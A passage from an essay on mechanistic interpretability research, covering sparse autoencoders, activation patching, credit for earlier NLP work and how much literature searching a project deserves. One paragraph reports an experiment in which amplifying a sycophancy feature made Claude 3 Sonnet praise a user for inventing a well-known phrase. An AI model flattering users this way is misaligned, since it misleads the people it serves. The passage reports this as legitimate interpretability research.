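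Readers of the post disagreed about how serious the problem was. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the similarity between reverse-engineering a network and automatically writing programs, another of Casper's examples. Another argued that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable. A third suggested that causal scrubbing, a way of testing hypotheses about a model's internals, might be another case, since it looked close to earlier research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger and others.

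The split between the communities has narrowed since then. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes the clash as part of the field's origins and includes the mechanistic side's reply that detailed explanations of mechanisms brought deeper insight into how models behave. A newer survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes scattered communities coming together under one name and includes research from as early as 1986 in the field's history. Casper and Nanda both co-wrote the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, and Nanda's September 2025 guide lists the labs of Andreas, Belinkov and Wiegreffe among good places to do interpretability research. Beginners can still miss earlier work, however, because papers from 2018 use older vocabulary.

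### Sparse autoencoders and word vectors

Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence is social media posts, which show that people were annoyed but not how much work anyone had repeated. Two methods now standard in the field allow a closer check of the repetition.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. If x is a vector of activations and x̂ is its reconstruction, the network computes:

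c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, and c gives the amount of each direction in x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training looks for the M and b that minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant α times the sum of the entries of c, and it pushes most of those entries to zero.

The mathematics goes back at least to the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to model the visual cortex. NLP researchers later applied it to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words, and in 2018 Subramanian and colleagues did so with a sparse autoencoder. They used the same basic technique and also hoped to find interpretable parts.

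Unlike word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, a transformer's activations depend on context and feed into its later computations. This let Cunningham and colleagues test whether the directions they found affected the model. Removing a single direction in an early layer made the model worse at predicting gender from a name, more effectively and with less disruption than two existing methods. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 Anthropic report, researchers held a direction for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum value. Claude 3 Sonnet then congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The closest predecessor was a 2021 paper in which Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer.

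Cunningham and colleagues cited Yun's paper and Olshausen and Field in the October 2023 version of their paper, but none of the research on word vectors. They could have found that research, since Anthropic researchers who developed a similar method in parallel cited it.

When the team announced its paper in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a reader listed seven related papers and asked whether the team had looked for similar ideas in the academic literature. One of the researchers replied that they had done a fair bit of searching, focused on sparse coding, and had found little beyond Yun's work. The researcher had seen almost none of the seven papers and said this suggested "a big hole in my knowledge". The October version of the team's paper cites three of the seven.

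The reader's list covered training models to be sparse from the start, and also omitted the word-vector papers. An experienced team had searched under roughly the right heading and a well-informed outsider had then helped, but the published references still left out a whole line of research. This is good evidence that searches miss relevant work. It only weakly suggests that the team wasted work, because the experiments on transformers were new and the team may have known of papers it didn't cite.

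### Activation patching and causal mediation analysis

Activation patching is closer to a case of renaming. Suppose prompt x mentions a nurse, prompt x′ is the same except that it mentions a man, and y measures how strongly the model prefers "she" to "he" as the next word. The researcher runs the model on x but replaces the activations z of one component with their values from x′. The effect is:

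y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

If the preference changes a lot, the component probably carries information about gender. In causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, this same quantity is the indirect effect, the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate variable. The direct effect comes from changing the prompt while keeping the component as it was:

y(x′, z(x)) − y(x, z(x))

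According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two 2020 papers were the first to apply activation patching to neural networks, one by Vig and colleagues on gender bias in language models and the other by Geiger and colleagues. In his 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year on locating and editing facts in a language model. He classed patching, but not ROME, as mechanistic interpretability, even though ROME uses patching.

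Cunningham and colleagues later extended the method by patching single directions from their dictionary, where earlier researchers had patched whole components. They also described patching as a form of causal mediation analysis and cited Vig's paper, so readers could have learned of the connection by 2023.

A beginner who followed a guide's wrong credit would have looked for the origins of patching in 2022 and might have missed the distinction between direct and indirect effects. They could then find a component with a large indirect effect and conclude that it explains the whole behaviour, when the direct effect is just as large. The wrong credit doesn't show that anyone unknowingly repeated the 2020 experiments.

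### Nanda's replies

Nanda doesn't think repeating known work is much of a loss in throwaway projects. He told a reader who asked about judging unexplored questions to focus on "learning how to do anything at all". The reader had assumed that a literature review could confirm a question was new, so the exchange didn't cover searches that miss earlier work, but Nanda's answer applies to them too. A learner who unknowingly repeats a three-day experiment has still practised writing code and interpreting results. The exception is a learner who makes a known mistake without noticing, because they may carry a false belief into the next project.

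Nanda is stricter about full projects. In the same guide, he calls repeating earlier work "a common mistake in mech interp" and says people have much less of an excuse now that language models can do literature reviews. He tells readers to check first, but says it is fine to replicate work deliberately or to try to show that earlier work was shoddy. He and his critics largely agree on this point.

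Checking first works only if the search does. An empty result looks the same whether nobody has done the work or the search has missed it. Let p be the chance that the work exists and q the chance that a search finds it if it does. After an empty search, the chance that the work exists anyway is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an experiment has already been done. If a search would find such work 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 11%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 23%, so the researcher has learned very little.

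Nanda also answers that a good mentor will know the earlier work. That helps, but a mentor can have the same gaps in knowledge as their community, as Nanda's credit to ROME shows.

### How much searching a project deserves

A rough calculation shows why the same search can be excessive for one project and inadequate for another. If H is the length of the project in hours and L is the share of its value that is lost if the work turns out to be known, then:

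expected hours saved = p × q × H × L

The figures below are assumptions, with p set at 0.3 throughout. A mini-project that repeats known work loses only a small share of its value because the learner still gets the practice, while a paper loses a large share because most of its value depends on being new.

| Project | Length | Share of value lost | Hours saved if q = 0.7 | Hours saved if q = 0.3 |
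|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | 24 hours | 20% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two-week sprint | 80 hours | 70% | 12 | 5 |
| Paper | 480 hours | 90% | 91 | 39 |

Both values of q are plausible, but neither was measured. In the test by Ding and colleagues, the best AI agent usually found at least one relevant paper but missed most of them. The chance of finding a paper that reports the result could therefore be high or low, depending on how many there are and what they call it.

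On these numbers, checking for novelty before a mini-project is worth an hour at most. The 40-hour plan's first search takes three hours, which is justified because the search also turns up a result to reproduce, a baseline and the known pitfalls. The formula leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out false alarms, which matter because AI systems tend to describe new questions as largely answered.

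For a paper, a low q can look like a reason to search less, since the search saves 39 hours instead of 91. In fact it is a reason to search better. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.7 saves another 52 hours on a paper, about 7 on a sprint and about half an hour on a mini-project. One more hour of searching pays for itself if it raises q by more than:

1 / (p × H × L)

That is less than one percentage point for a paper, about 6 points for a sprint and 69 points for a mini-project. So someone planning a paper should keep looking long after the first search finds nothing, as long as each new search looks somewhere different.

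### Better searches

Asking a specialist may raise q more than any other single step, and it may take less than an hour. Nanda suggests emailing papers' first authors, who tend to have more time than famous senior colleagues, and starting with a small request such as feedback on a project idea. The beginner can ask who has done something similar and what they called it. It makes sense to ask someone outside the community that produced the beginner's reading list, such as an NLP researcher who has published at BlackboxNLP. The sparse autoencoder team got its seven papers from a stranger only after announcing its results.

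Searching under older names takes even less effort. These pairs come mostly from the critics and cases above. The terms in each row are related but not interchangeable, so a researcher has to read the older papers before concluding that they contain the same result.

| Term in recent papers | Older or parallel terms to try |
|---|---|
| Superposition, polysemantic neurons | Entanglement, disentanglement, distributed coding |
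| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, dictionary learning |
| Activation patching | Causal mediation analysis |
| Causal scrubbing | Causal abstraction |
| Steering vectors | Word-vector analogies |
| Contrast-consistent search (finding a truth direction without labels) | Contrastive probing |

If a method isn't in the table, the learner can describe it to an AI tool without using its current name, ask what other fields would call it, and limit a second search to papers from before 2021. Surveys of the older literature are another source of names. Casper recommends *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey he co-wrote, in which only one of the 21 subsections is about circuits.

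The learner should also search again once there is a result, because a result is easier to look up than a plan. Searching for whether probes find grammar in a model will bring up hundreds of papers, but searching for probes that do just as well on an untrained model is specific enough to lead to the research on random embeddings.

Suppose the first search for an 80-hour sprint had a q of 0.3 and found nothing, and the learner searches again after 20 hours, once they have a result. If the second search has a 70% chance of finding work that the first one missed, it saves about 7 hours on average, compared with 5 for the first search, even though a quarter of the sprint is already over.

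If the second search finds the same experiment, the learner can turn the project into a replication, comparing the numbers with the published ones and looking for the cause of any difference. They can then spend the remaining hours on a question the earlier researchers left open.
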